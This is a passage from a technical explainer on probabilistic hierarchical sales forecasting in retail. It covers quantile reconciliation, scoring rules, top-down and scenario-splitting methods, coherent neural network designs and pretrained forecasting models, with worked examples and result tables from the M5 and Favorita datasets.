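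The gap depends on how demand at the two stores moves together. With correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total is $3\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$:

| Correlation between stores | Standard deviation of the total | 95% quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.00 | 24.9 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 27.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.20 | 28.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.85 | 29.6 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 29.9 |

The quantiles add up only when the stores are perfectly correlated, because otherwise their extreme days don't always coincide. If demand is normally distributed, the sum of quantiles above the median is never too low, but for slow-moving products it can be. Hu and Kang give the example of two independent products that each have a 4% chance of selling one unit and otherwise sell nothing. Both 95% quantiles are zero, but there is a 7.8% chance that at least one unit sells, so the 95% quantile of the total is one.

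In the travel data, adding up the regions' 95% quantiles overstated the national 95% quantile by about 3.2 million trips a quarter. The gap was typically 1.6 times the range between the national 5% and 95% quantiles. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the method used to estimate the correlations pulls them toward zero.

The analyst has to make the forecast distributions agree across levels and then read off the quantiles. Hu and Kang prove that no linear method, including least squares and MinT, gives the right quantiles for every set of normal forecasts when it reconciles the quantiles as if they were ordinary forecasts, except at the median.

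Reconciliation can also be a poor way to divide stock. Hu and Kang give an example in which 85 units have to cover two stores with expected demand of 40 and 60. The smaller store has more uncertain demand, and a missed sale there costs nine times as much as a leftover unit, compared with 1.5 times at the larger one. The cheapest split is 51 units for the smaller store and 34 for the larger. Reconciliation weighted by error variance gives them 28 and 57, which raises the expected cost by 58%, because it cuts the more uncertain forecast more even though the smaller store needs the extra stock.

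### What a coherent distribution is

*Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) defines a coherent distribution as one that gives positive probability only to outcomes that add up. In practice, it is often a list of simulated scenarios, each with a figure for every series:

| Scenario | Store A | Store B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
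| 2 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| 5 | 7 | 14 | 21 |

Every row adds up, but the highest figures do not: 15 and 14 sum to 29, while the highest total is 26.

### Simulating, reconciling and reordering

The most direct method is to simulate all bottom-level series jointly and add up each scenario. This requires a model of how sales of every product in every store vary with all the others, and the M5's bottom level has about 465 million pairs of series. One shortcut is to treat each past day as a scenario, since actual sales add up across levels and reflect the real correlations. But this method uses old sales levels and ignores trends. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026), in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, found the shortcut adequate for single products in the M5 data but very poor for the company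 total.

An analyst who has forecasts at every level can simulate draws from them and reconcile each one. Nugteren and colleagues note that the matrices $\mathbf{S}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ apply to a single draw just as they do to a point forecast. If a draw has 24 units for the total, 8 for store A and 13 for store B, least squares changes these to 23, 9 and 14. The draws must have realistic correlations before reconciliation. If store errors tend to move together but the analyst draws each series independently, the reconciled range for the total will be too narrow.

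The analyst can also reorder separate simulations. Shuffling store B's column in the table changes the totals but not the range for each store, so the analyst can choose the order that best matches how the stores move together. If store A had its largest past error on a day when store B had its third largest, the analyst pairs A's highest draw, 15, with B's third highest, 11. Sorting both columns from low to high would imply perfect correlation, and the highest total would be 29. Nixtla's software offers reordering as `permbu`. The method needs enough past days to establish the ranks, and Zambon and colleagues say that existing versions don't scale easily to large hierarchies with short histories.

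### Conditioning, and small counts

Conditioning starts from a distribution that includes outcomes that don't add up, and keeps only those that do. *Reconciling Hierarchical Forecasts via Bayes' Rule* (2019) updates the store forecasts by treating the forecast of the total as a noisy observation of the sum of the stores. Hu and Kang show that, for normal distributions, conditioning and MinT give the same result if they use the same covariance matrix.

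The two methods differ for small counts because least squares can produce fractions, while conditioning uses only whole units. Suppose a draw has two units for the total, one for store A and none for store B. Least squares changes these to 1.67, 1.33 and 0.33, which round back to the original numbers, and those don't add up.

Suppose two stores each have a 20% chance of selling one unit, independently, and otherwise sell nothing. A separate model of the total gives a 50% chance of no sales, 40% of one unit and 10% of two. Conditioning multiplies the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one:

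| Sales at A and B | Store forecasts | Total's forecast for that sum | Conditioned | Top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 64% | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 16% | 40% | 14% | 20% |
| 0 and 1 | 16% | 40% | 14% | 20% |
| 1 and 1 | 4% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

The store forecasts imply average total sales of 0.4 units and the other model's forecast averages 0.6, but the conditioned forecast averages only 0.3. It is lower than both because zero sales is the most likely outcome in each forecast, and multiplying them treats this as two independent pieces of evidence. That is questionable when both models learned from the same sales history.

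The top-down version in the last column keeps the probabilities for the total and uses the store forecasts only to divide each possible total between the stores, so its expected total is still 0.6 units.

*Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series* (Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2024) developed conditioning methods for hierarchies that mix small counts at the bottom with smooth totals. The top-down method assumes that the bottom-level forecasts are independent, so the range those forecasts imply for a large sum is too narrow. In the 2026 study, the available software for these methods failed on both the M5 and Favorita data.

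### Scoring a range

Retailers never observe a quantile, only sales, so they need a score that is lowest on average when the quantile is right. The pinball loss for a forecast $q$ of the $\alpha$ quantile and actual sales $y$ is

$$
\text{PL}_\alpha(q, y) =
\begin{cases}
\alpha\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\
(1-\alpha)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q .
\end{cases}
$$

For the 95% quantile, the loss is 2.85 when sales are three units above the forecast and 0.15 when they are three units below it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error.

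The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution. With $F(x)$ as the forecast probability that sales are at most $x$,

$$
\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dx = 2\int_0^1 \text{PL}_\alpha(q_\alpha, y)\,d\alpha ,
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is one if $x$ is at least $y$ and zero otherwise. The score is in units of sales, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. Suppose one forecast has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has the same mean and a standard deviation of 6. If 10 units sell, the narrow forecast scores 0.70 and the wide one 1.40. If 16 sell, the narrow one scores 4.36 and the wide one 3.61.

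Both scores are computed for one series at a time, so the analyst has to score the totals as well as the stores to detect wrong correlations between stores. The M5 Uncertainty competition asked for nine quantiles per series and scored them at all twelve levels. Its weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL) scales each series' loss the same way as the MASE.

### Splitting a boosted-tree forecast between stores

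*Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* describes a fast top-down method for producing quantiles at the bottom level:

1. LightGBM forecasts each product's sales in all stores together, using its last 100 days of sales.
2. Each store gets a share of that forecast equal to its share of the product's past sales.
3. The store's forecast becomes the mean of a Poisson distribution, or of a negative binomial distribution, which allows a variance above the mean.
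4. The analyst reads the quantiles from that distribution.

If a chain is expected to sell 12 tins of soup tomorrow and a store has a 10% share, the store's mean forecast is 1.2 tins. The 95% quantile is three tins with a Poisson distribution and four with a negative binomial distribution whose variance, estimated from the store's past sales, is 2.4.

All the versions with Poisson distributions would have placed in the top 50 of 892 teams on the M5's bottom level. The negative binomial versions did worse, probably because the variance over five years of sales no longer described recent sales. Training LightGBM with a standard loss took about two minutes.

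The researchers also tested the method at a large Indonesian online retailer, where the upper level was a catalogue entry, such as one phone model, and the lower level was its variants, such as the green version of that phone. The table shows the WSPL of the 10% and 90% quantile forecasts for about 18,000 variants over 28 days. "Erratic" products sell often but in uneven amounts.

| Method | Smooth | Erratic | Lumpy | Intermittent |
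|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of past sales | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.180 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.370 | 0.457 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| DeepAR, a neural network | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.172 |
| LightGBM trained for each quantile | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.174 |
| Top-down LightGBM, Tweedie loss | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.180 |
| Top-down linear regression | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.174 |

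The top-down rows use negative binomial distributions. Training LightGBM directly for each quantile and each day ahead reduced the loss by 3% to 9% compared with top-down LightGBM, but took about 12 days instead of 22 minutes. For intermittent products, top-down LightGBM was no better than using the quantiles of past sales.

A linear regression did at least as well as boosted trees in the top-down method, and it was clearly better on the Favorita data. The models used only past sales, not prices or promotions. The results therefore support the top-down shortcut more than they support boosted trees.

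### Splitting whole scenarios

The method gives each store its own distribution but doesn't link them, so it can't produce a range for the chain or a department. Zambon and colleagues produce such ranges by splitting simulated scenarios instead of point forecasts. On the M5 data, they forecast only the 154 series that aren't for individual products, using exponential smoothing with holidays and food-benefit days. They reconcile these forecasts and draw scenarios for each department in each store.

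The method then repeatedly splits each draw in two until it reaches single products. For the Hobbies 1 department, which has 416 products, it divides sales between two groups of 208, then divides each group's sales between two groups of 104, and so on. It estimates the probability of each split from how the two groups' sales have varied together, giving more weight to recent weeks. A copula, a formula that joins two separate distributions with a chosen degree of dependence, models that relationship. Adding up the product draws gives coherent scenarios at every level.

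The table gives the WSPL on the last 28 days of the M5 data:

| Method | Company total | Stores | Product-stores | Average of twelve levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting scenarios | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.272 | 0.164 |
| Splitting point forecasts, then adding independent draws | 0.122 | 0.174 | 0.306 | 0.215 |
| HINT, a neural network with coherent output | 0.268 | 0.278 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| Same-weekday forecasts, reconciled | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
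| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.509 | 0.473 | 0.310 | 0.436 |

The method that splits point forecasts adapts the earlier top-down method, using exponential smoothing instead of LightGBM. For products in individual stores, its loss was 12% higher than that of splitting scenarios. For the company total, where ignoring the links between series matters most, its loss was 65% higher. Reconciliation started from poor base forecasts, which only repeated past sales from the same weekday.

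Further tests suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the upper-level forecasts. Removing the calendar variables raised the average M5 loss by 18%, and not reconciling the upper forecasts raised it by 9%. Treating the two sides of every split as independent lowered the average M5 loss by 0.6%, probably because the department scenarios already contained most of the shared movement. On Favorita, the same change raised the average loss by 4.7%.

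Splitting scenarios also had the lowest average loss on Favorita, at 0.183 compared with 0.196 for past sales on the same weekday. For single products in single stores, it beat the distribution of all past sales by only 3%. Each dataset had one 28-day test period.

### Conditioning on pasta sales

Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, tested conditioning on a hierarchy small enough for it, the daily sales of 118 pasta products from four brands. They forecast the products with a model suited to sparse sales, and the brands and total with exponential smoothing. For MinT, they used exponential smoothing throughout. The table gives the RMSSE and the scaled pinball loss at three quantiles, averaged over all 123 series and two 28-day periods:

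| Forecasts | RMSSE | 75% quantile | 97.5% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models, not reconciled | 0.741 | 0.433 | 0.138 | 0.052 |
| Mixed models, conditioned | 0.733 | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.057 |
| Mixed models, top-down conditioning | 0.796 | 0.442 | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| Exponential smoothing, not reconciled | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.159 | 0.060 |
| Exponential smoothing, MinT | 0.799 | 0.572 | 0.158 | 0.058 |

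Nearly all of conditioning's large advantage over MinT was already present in the base forecasts, before reconciliation. MinT hardly changed its base forecasts, while conditioning improved its own by 1% on the RMSSE and 3% at the 75% quantile. At the 99.5% quantile, conditioning raised the loss from 0.052 to 0.057, although a statistical test did not clearly distinguish the methods there. Conditioning tends to narrow the distributions it combines, which may improve forecasts in the middle of the range but leave too little stock for the busiest days.

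## How neural networks use the hierarchy

A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the loss. Boosted trees normally return one number per row, but a network can return forecasts for every series in the hierarchy at once, so researchers can build the adding-up rules into the network. They have developed several methods for doing this, mostly between 2021 and 2023, and have tested them more often on travel and employment data than on retail sales.

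### Learned vectors for products and stores

A network needs some way to represent stores before it can share information between them. The number in "store 412" is an arbitrary label, so the traditional approach gives the network one input per store, set to 1 for that store and 0 for all others. The network then treats every store as unrelated to the rest.

Guo and Berkhahn (2016), in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, forecast daily sales for 1,115 Rossmann drugstores. They represented each store by a vector of ten numbers, learned in training along with the network's other weights. Connecting a separate input for each store to a first layer of 1,000 units takes 1,115,000 weights. Using the vectors takes 21,150, of which 10,000 are shared by all stores. Stores with similar vectors get similar forecasts under the same conditions, so the forecast for a store that has rarely run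 a promotion draws on how similar stores responded to theirs.

The day of the week, the month, the German state and the other inputs got vectors too. Guo and Berkhahn then fed the finished vectors to other kinds of model. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error on the last 10% of the data, after training on 200,000 randomly chosen rows:

| Model | Without vectors | With vectors |
|---|---|---|
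| Neural network | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Boosted trees | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| Random forest | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.0% | 11.6% |

The trees gained much more from the store vectors than the network did, probably because none of the inputs described past sales. Without the vectors, a tree could learn how much each store sells only by splitting repeatedly on an arbitrary store number, whereas the main direction in the vectors tracked sales closely. Trees that already use a store's recent average sales would probably gain less. The vectors helped the network only when it forecast a later period. When the test rows were a random sample from the same period as the training rows, the network's error was 7.0% with or without them.

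Researchers still use the Rossmann data for this purpose. *Universal Embeddings of Tabular Data* (2025) learns vectors without using sales as the target, then predicts each store's sales divided by that store's average. Dividing by the average removes the differences in sales volume that the 2016 vectors mainly captured. Neither set of vectors helps with a store that opens after training, because the network had no data from which to learn that store's vector.

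### A penalty for forecasts that do not add up

Nothing so far connects a department's vector to those of its products. Paria, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchically Regularized Deep Forecasting*, added that connection. Their forecast for series $i$ has two parts:

$$
\hat{y}_i = \underbrace{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i^{\text{past}}}_{\text{own recent sales}} + \underbrace{\boldsymbol{\theta}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}}_{\text{shared patterns}} .
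$$

The network produces the coefficients $\mathbf{a}$ and a few shared patterns $\mathbf{b}$, such as a weekly cycle, and both can change from day to day. The vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ sets how strongly series $i$ follows each pattern.

The first part always adds up. If every series uses the same formula, say half of yesterday's sales plus half of last Saturday's, then applying it to two stores and adding the results gives the same number as applying it to their total. The second part adds up only if the vectors do. Paria and colleagues divide each aggregate by the number of bottom-level series in it, so a department's vector should equal the average of its products' vectors. They encourage this with a penalty:

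$$
\sum_{p}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}(p)} \|\boldsymbol{\theta}_p - \boldsymbol{\theta}_i\|^2 ,
$$

where $\mathcal{L}(p)$ is the set of bottom-level series in aggregate $p$. If two products have values of 1 and 3, the penalty is lowest when the department's value is 2. But it is then still 2, and it falls to zero only if both products move to the department's value. The penalty therefore also pools the products, pulling each toward its group.

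The test used 28 days of sales to forecast the next seven. The table gives the absolute error as a percentage of sales at four levels of the M5 data, averaged over ten training runs. The bottom level is probably each product's sales across all stores, since a 28% error would be implausibly low for the sparse product-store series. "Learned weights" means empirical risk minimisation, which fits the adjustments to past errors.

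| Method | Company total | Second level | Third level | Bottom level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, one for all series | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 28.2 | 12.7 |
| Standard network, reconciled with learned weights | 5.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Shared patterns, no penalty | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 27.9 | 11.6 |
| Shared patterns, with penalty | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 27.9 | 11.3 |

The new design lowered the average error by 1.4 points, of which the penalty accounts for only 0.3. The rest comes from the shared patterns, which use no information about the hierarchy. Deep Factors, another network built on shared patterns, ignores the hierarchy and also averaged 11.6. The penalty helped most for the company total and made no difference at the bottom level, much like the hierarchical loss that Sprangers and colleagues later tried with boosted trees. On the Favorita grocery data, the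 penalized model had a lower average error than the standard network (12.3 against 13.0) but a higher error at the bottom level (21.0 against 20.3).

The penalized forecasts still didn't add up. On the M5 data, the forecast for the company total differed from the one implied by the bottom-level forecasts by 3.0% of sales, compared with 3.5% without the penalty and 4.2% for the standard network. The forecast's error was 4.8%, so the mismatch was more than half as large. On Favorita the penalty worked much better and left a mismatch of 0.4%.

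### Penalizing whole distributions

Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *When Rigidity Hurts*, applied a penalty to forecast distributions. Their network, PROFHiT, gives each series a normal distribution. Suppose the total has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the store distributions imply a sum with mean $m'$ and variance $s'^2$, and $d = m - m'$. The penalty is

$$
\frac{s^2 + d^2}{4s'^2} + \frac{s'^2 + d^2}{4s^2} - \frac{1}{2} ,
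$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Before this step, the network adjusts each series' forecast by mixing it with a weighted combination of all the others, and training sets the weights.

The method calculates $s'^2$ by adding up the store variances, which is correct only if the stores' errors are independent. Suppose two stores have standard deviations of 3 and 4, and a heatwave makes their errors perfectly correlated. The total's true standard deviation is 7, but the penalty pulls the forecast standard deviation toward 5. Correct forecasts would have a penalty of 0.12, which the network could reduce by making the range for the total too narrow.

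The table gives the CRPS, where lower is better. In the first three datasets, the lower-level series sum exactly to the higher-level ones. The flu and Covid figures come from separate reports for states, regions and the country, so their sums don't quite match. The first two rows use the same kind of network that supplies PROFHiT's initial forecasts.

| Method | Travel | Employment | Wikipedia views | Flu | Covid symptoms |
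|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial network alone | 0.21 | 0.071 | 0.287 | 0.460 | 5.53 |
| Initial network, then MinT | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.243 | 0.630 | 5.39 |
| PROFHiT without the penalty | 0.18 | 0.043 | 0.227 | 0.248 | 1.17 |
| PROFHiT | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.184 | 0.250 | 1.43 |

The penalty reduced the CRPS by 19% to 40% on data that add up. Kamarthi and colleagues designed it to be flexible enough for data that don't. On such data, however, the network scored as well or better without the penalty, though its stated probabilities were less reliable. PROFHiT's large lead on the health data must come mainly from something other than the penalty. Giving each series its own final weights is a good candidate, since sharing all the weights worsened the Covid score from 1.43 to 2.64.

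The MinT result for travel looks odd. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, also on Australian travel, MinT raised the average squared error by about 5%, but here it more than doubled the CRPS. This version of the data has 555 series and only 228 months, so MinT may have estimated the error covariances badly. PROFHiT's advantage over reconciliation on travel may come more from a poor MinT run than from the penalty.

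### A penalty on the last layer

A penalty on forecasts that don't add up applies only to the days the network trains on. *CoRe* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes the weights of the last layer. That layer forecasts each series by multiplying the series' row of weights by a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$ from the layer before and adding a constant. Suppose the constants for stores A and B sum to the constant for the total. If the stores' rows are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ and the total's row is $(3, 4)$, the forecasts add up for any $\mathbf{z}$, even during a promotion unlike any in the training data. If the total's row is $(3.1, 4)$, its forecast differs from the sum of the store forecasts by 0.1 times the first number in $\mathbf{z}$. The penalty is the size of such differences in the weights, plus the size of those in the constants. An extra step keeps the numbers in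 $\mathbf{z}$ to a similar scale, so that a small penalty implies a small mismatch between forecasts.

When this penalty is zero, the network's total row equals the sum of its store rows, so the network is equivalent to one that forecasts only the bottom level and adds up the results. The only difference from ordinary bottom-up forecasting is that training counts errors at every level, as the hierarchical loss does for boosted trees.

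### A projection layer

Penalties leave some mismatch, and a projection removes it. Rangapuram, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series*, put reconciliation inside the network and train through it. *Hierarchical Data Forecasting for the Business Sector*, a thesis that applies the method, describes the steps:

1. A recurrent network, which reads the sales history one period at a time, produces a mean and a variance for every series at every level.
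2. The method draws random samples from those distributions.
3. It multiplies each sample by a fixed matrix $\mathbf{M}$, which makes it add up.
4. It calculates the loss, such as the CRPS, from the adjusted samples.

If $\mathbf{A}$ again holds the adding-up rules, the matrix is

$$
\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A}'(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}')^{-1}\mathbf{A}
= \frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}
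$$

for a total and two stores. This is least-squares reconciliation, applied to every sample. Training can work backwards through steps 2 and 3 because each adjusted sample is a smooth function of the means and variances, given the random draws.

For forecasts of a single number, a network whose projection layer follows a linear layer can represent exactly the same forecasts as a bottom-level network with its outputs added up. Multiplying the linear layer's weights by $\mathbf{M}$ gives a total row equal to the sum of the store rows, and any set of rows with this property is possible. The projection still changes how the network trains.

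For distributions, the projection does add something, because it links the samples from step 2, which are independent across series. But with two stores, the adjusted samples are positively correlated only if the variance of the total in step 1 is more than twice the sum of the store variances. To represent a heatwave that raises sales in both stores, the network therefore has to start with an exaggerated range for the total. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* criticizes the standard projection for treating the errors of all the initial forecasts equally, and proposes learning a more flexible one. *ProCAST*, by Xue, Dong and colleagues, also uses a projection, applying it to totals such as category sales and the items within them.

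In 2021, Paria and colleagues tested the projection layer on retail data, where it did much worse than the standard network. Its average error was 21.3% against 12.7% on the M5, and 24.5% against 13.0% on Favorita. The projection network takes the whole hierarchy as input, so its number of weights grows with the number of series. Even a version with fifty times as many weights did much worse than their own model. They wrote this implementation themselves and adapted it to predict single numbers instead of distributions, so the original may do better. On the much smaller travel dataset, the projection network slightly beat the standard network, with an error of 20.8% against 21.1%.

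### One joint distribution for the bottom level

A network can also forecast the bottom-level series jointly and get everything else by addition. *Probabilistic Hierarchical Forecasting with Deep Poisson Mixtures* (2021) does this with a set of scenarios. In scenario $k$, which has probability $w_k$, series $j$ has expected sales of $\lambda_{jk}$, and sales are independent given the scenario. For one day,

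$$
P(b_1, \dots, b_m) = \sum_k w_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} \text{Poisson}(b_j \mid \lambda_{jk}) .
$$

Suppose two stores each expect to sell 0.5 units on a quiet day and 1.5 on a busy one, and both kinds of day are equally likely. Sales in the two stores are correlated because busy days are busy for both, so the variance of total sales is 3.0, compared with 2.5 if the stores were independent. Within each kind of day, the stores' sales are independent Poisson variables, and the sum of such variables is also Poisson. Total sales are therefore Poisson with mean 1 on quiet days and 3 on busy ones.

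The later version of *Probabilistic hierarchical forecasting with deep poisson mixtures* reports a CRPS 11.8% lower than existing coherent models on Australian travel data and 8.1% lower on Favorita. It reports no such gain on San Francisco highway traffic, where the researchers assigned road sensors to groups at random. This suggests the method benefits from real similarities between the series in a group.

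*CLOVER* (2023) replaces the scenarios with a few continuous factors. Each bottom-level series has its own mean and noise, plus a sensitivity to each factor:

$$
b_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j z_j + \sum_{k} F_{jk}\,\epsilon_k ,
$$

where the $z_j$ and $\epsilon_k$ are independent standard normal draws. If two stores each have $\sigma = 3$ and a sensitivity of 2 to one common factor, the total has a standard deviation of 5.8 instead of the 5.1 it would have without that correlation. Ten factors for the M5's bottom level would need about 305,000 sensitivities for each forecast day, while a separate correlation for every pair of series would need 465 million. The paper reports an average gain of 15% over the second-best method on six datasets.

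Normal draws suit large series better than sparse ones because a normal distribution for a product that averages half a unit a day includes negative sales. The Poisson version avoids this problem.

A more recent M5 test by Zambon and colleagues is less encouraging for coherent networks. HINT, a network of this general type, was far worse than splitting scenarios at forecasting the company total and slightly worse at forecasting sales of products in individual stores.

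### Learned shares

Networks can also forecast from the top down. Das, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting*, train one model to forecast the distribution of the total and the shares that split each parent series into its children. These shares can change over time, whereas classical top-down forecasting keeps them fixed.

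The shares are also uncertain, so the model describes them with a Dirichlet distribution. This has one positive parameter per child, and a child's average share is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Parameters of 6 and 4 give stores A and B average shares of 60% and 40%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Parameters of 60 and 40 give the same averages, but a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The model can therefore predict both the average split and how much Saturday's split might differ from it. The shares in each draw sum to 1, so the children's simulated sales always add up to the simulated total.

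Das and colleagues report gains of up to 26% over the best existing methods on public datasets, and give a theoretical argument for preferring their top-down model to a bottom-up one. But the model needs a single tree, so a retailer with crossed product and store trees has to choose one order of splitting. Its Dirichlet shares are also never exactly zero, while about 60% of the M5's bottom-level figures are zero. The model seems best suited to splitting a company's sales among stores and departments, with another method for individual products.

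### Exact sums or small mismatches

Researchers disagree about whether a network should have to produce coherent forecasts. Kamarthi et al. and Cristian et al. argue that an exact constraint makes forecasts worse when the data themselves don't add up. Suppose a chain has five stores that each sell 20 units, but the detailed records for one are missing. The total is 100 and the four remaining stores sum to 80, so no coherent set of forecasts can be right for the total and all four stores. Least-squares projection of perfect forecasts lowers the total to 96 and raises each store to 24 units, which is 20% too high.

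Even when the data add up, the projection passes part of any error in the total on to the stores. A network trained through the projection can learn to avoid these errors if they recur, but not if they are random.

Cristian and colleagues compared the options using one recurrent network with different constraints. The table gives the absolute error relative to actual values on datasets that add up exactly, averaged over ten training runs:

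| Constraint | Road traffic | Employment | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Penalty on the last layer | 0.038 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| PROFHiT's penalty | 0.060 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Projection layer | 0.037 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The exact constraint did as well as the best penalty for traffic and employment, and only travel shows a large gap. A projection layer can represent any forecast that a fully coherent last layer can, so the gap probably comes from difficulty in training. Cristian and colleagues suggest that exact constraints can cause training to get stuck.

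They then removed a random 20% of the bottom-level series while keeping the original totals, and repeated this 20 times. On the traffic data, the projection layer's average squared error was 0.068, compared with 0.047 with no constraint and 0.043 with the last-layer penalty. Its error on the top-level total was twice that of the unconstrained network. On the employment data, all the constrained versions beat the unconstrained one. On the travel data, the unconstrained network was the most accurate overall, although it had been by far the worst on the complete data, which makes the travel results hard to interpret.

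Faulty data is a limited argument for soft constraints in retail. A store's sales equal the sum of its products' sales by definition if both come from the same tills. The two can differ if the store total includes something that the product file doesn't, such as café sales. The analyst can then add a series for the difference, which makes the data add up again and removes the reason for a soft constraint.

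### Training through the constraint, or correcting afterwards

Amazon's *New take on hierarchical time series forecasting improves accuracy* gives two reasons for training with the constraint in place. First, separate models can't use each other's forecasts, so the smoother series higher in the hierarchy can't improve the forecast for a sparse product series. Second, reconciliation works for the average case and may flatten unusual patterns that were good predictors in particular situations.

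A fair test would be to train one network without the constraint, reconcile its forecasts, and compare them with forecasts from the same network trained with the constraint. None of these studies does this. Cristian and colleagues use the same network in both cases but don't reconcile the unconstrained version's forecasts. Kamarthi and colleagues apply MinT to one kind of network and a projection layer to another. Paria and colleagues come closest on retail data. There, the standard network with learned reconciliation weights beat the projection layer by a wide margin, but the networks also differ in size and inputs.

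In their comparison, correcting the standard network's forecasts afterwards reduced its error on the M5 company total from 5.9% to 5.2% but increased its error at the bottom level from 28.2% to 28.6%. On Favorita, the error fell from 6.7% to 5.6% on the total and rose from 20.3% to 22.0% at the bottom level.

A constraint during training may help mainly by preventing overfitting. On the employment data, which have 57 series of 514 observations each, Cristian and colleagues saw the unconstrained network's training error fall almost to zero while its validation error rose sharply. A retailer with tens of thousands of series has far more data to limit overfitting, so the constraint may help less there.

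### Pretrained forecasting models

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used models trained in advance on large collections of time series, which can forecast a new series without further training. Early ones used only the history of the series being forecast. *Chronos-2* (2025) introduced a model from Amazon that can also use other series and extra inputs. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the model's training data included artificial groups of series, built from single ones, with many kinds of dependence between them.

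In *Chronos-2* (2026), the user gives every series a group number, and the model shares information only within a group. It forecasts three series numbered 1, 2 and 3 independently, but if all three are numbered 1, it uses each to help forecast the others. A group can also contain inputs such as a planned price, with future values filled in, or past customer counts, with future values left blank. The two earlier Chronos models accepted neither kind of input.

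A retailer could put a product's sales in ten stores into one group, together with their total, the price and the calendar. The calendar could matter a good deal, since including it cut the error for the company total by a quarter in the M5 organisers' benchmarks. But the group number only marks the series as belonging together, not which one is the total, so the store forecasts may not add up to the forecast for the total. The model also has no learned vectors for the retailer's own products and stores, so it has to infer their characteristics from their sales.

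The 2025 paper compares Chronos-2 with other pretrained models, including Google's TimesFM-2.5, on many forecasting tasks. The skill score is the average percentage reduction in error relative to a simple baseline, and leakage is the share of tasks whose data the model may have seen in training.

| Model | Win rate against other models | Skill score | Median run time | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
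| Chronos-2 | 87.9% | 35.5% | 3.6 seconds | 0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 74.4% | 30.3% | 16.9 seconds | 8% |
| TiRex | 75.1% | 30.0% | 1.4 seconds | 1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 58.7% | 27.3% | 2.5 seconds | 28% |
| Average of statistical models | 44.2% | 15.7% | 690.6 seconds | 0% |

Pretrained models were clearly better than classical ones here, and much faster. But the scores average over many kinds of data, so they don't show how well the models forecast the M5's sparse products, or whether a boosted-tree model trained on the retailer's own sales would beat them. The paper also tests Chronos-2 on retail tasks with inputs such as promotions, but it scores each series separately, so it doesn't measure whether a department's forecast agrees with the forecasts for its products.

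Reconciliation could make the forecasts add up across levels. The model returns quantiles for each series, but adding up the medians gives badly wrong totals for sparse products, whose medians are often zero. The analyst should first estimate each series' mean, for example by averaging many evenly spaced quantiles, and then reconcile the means. Ranges for the totals also depend on how the series move together, which separate quantiles for each series don't show.

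Pretrained models could greatly reduce the computation needed for learned forms of reconciliation. These methods need out-of-sample forecasts for past dates, which normally means refitting every model many times. A pretrained model could produce them without any fitting. But the M5 data have been public since 2020. If a model was trained on them, its errors on past dates would be smaller than its errors on new ones, and reconciliation would give its forecasts too much weight.

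## Sales competitions on Kaggle, 2014 to 2018

Most of the tests so far compare a few methods that one research group chose. Public contests attract hundreds of teams, which try to win with whatever methods work. On Kaggle, a company publishes past data and hides the data from the period that follows. Teams upload forecasts for the hidden period. The public leaderboard shows their scores on part of the hidden data, and the private leaderboard uses the rest to decide the final ranking.

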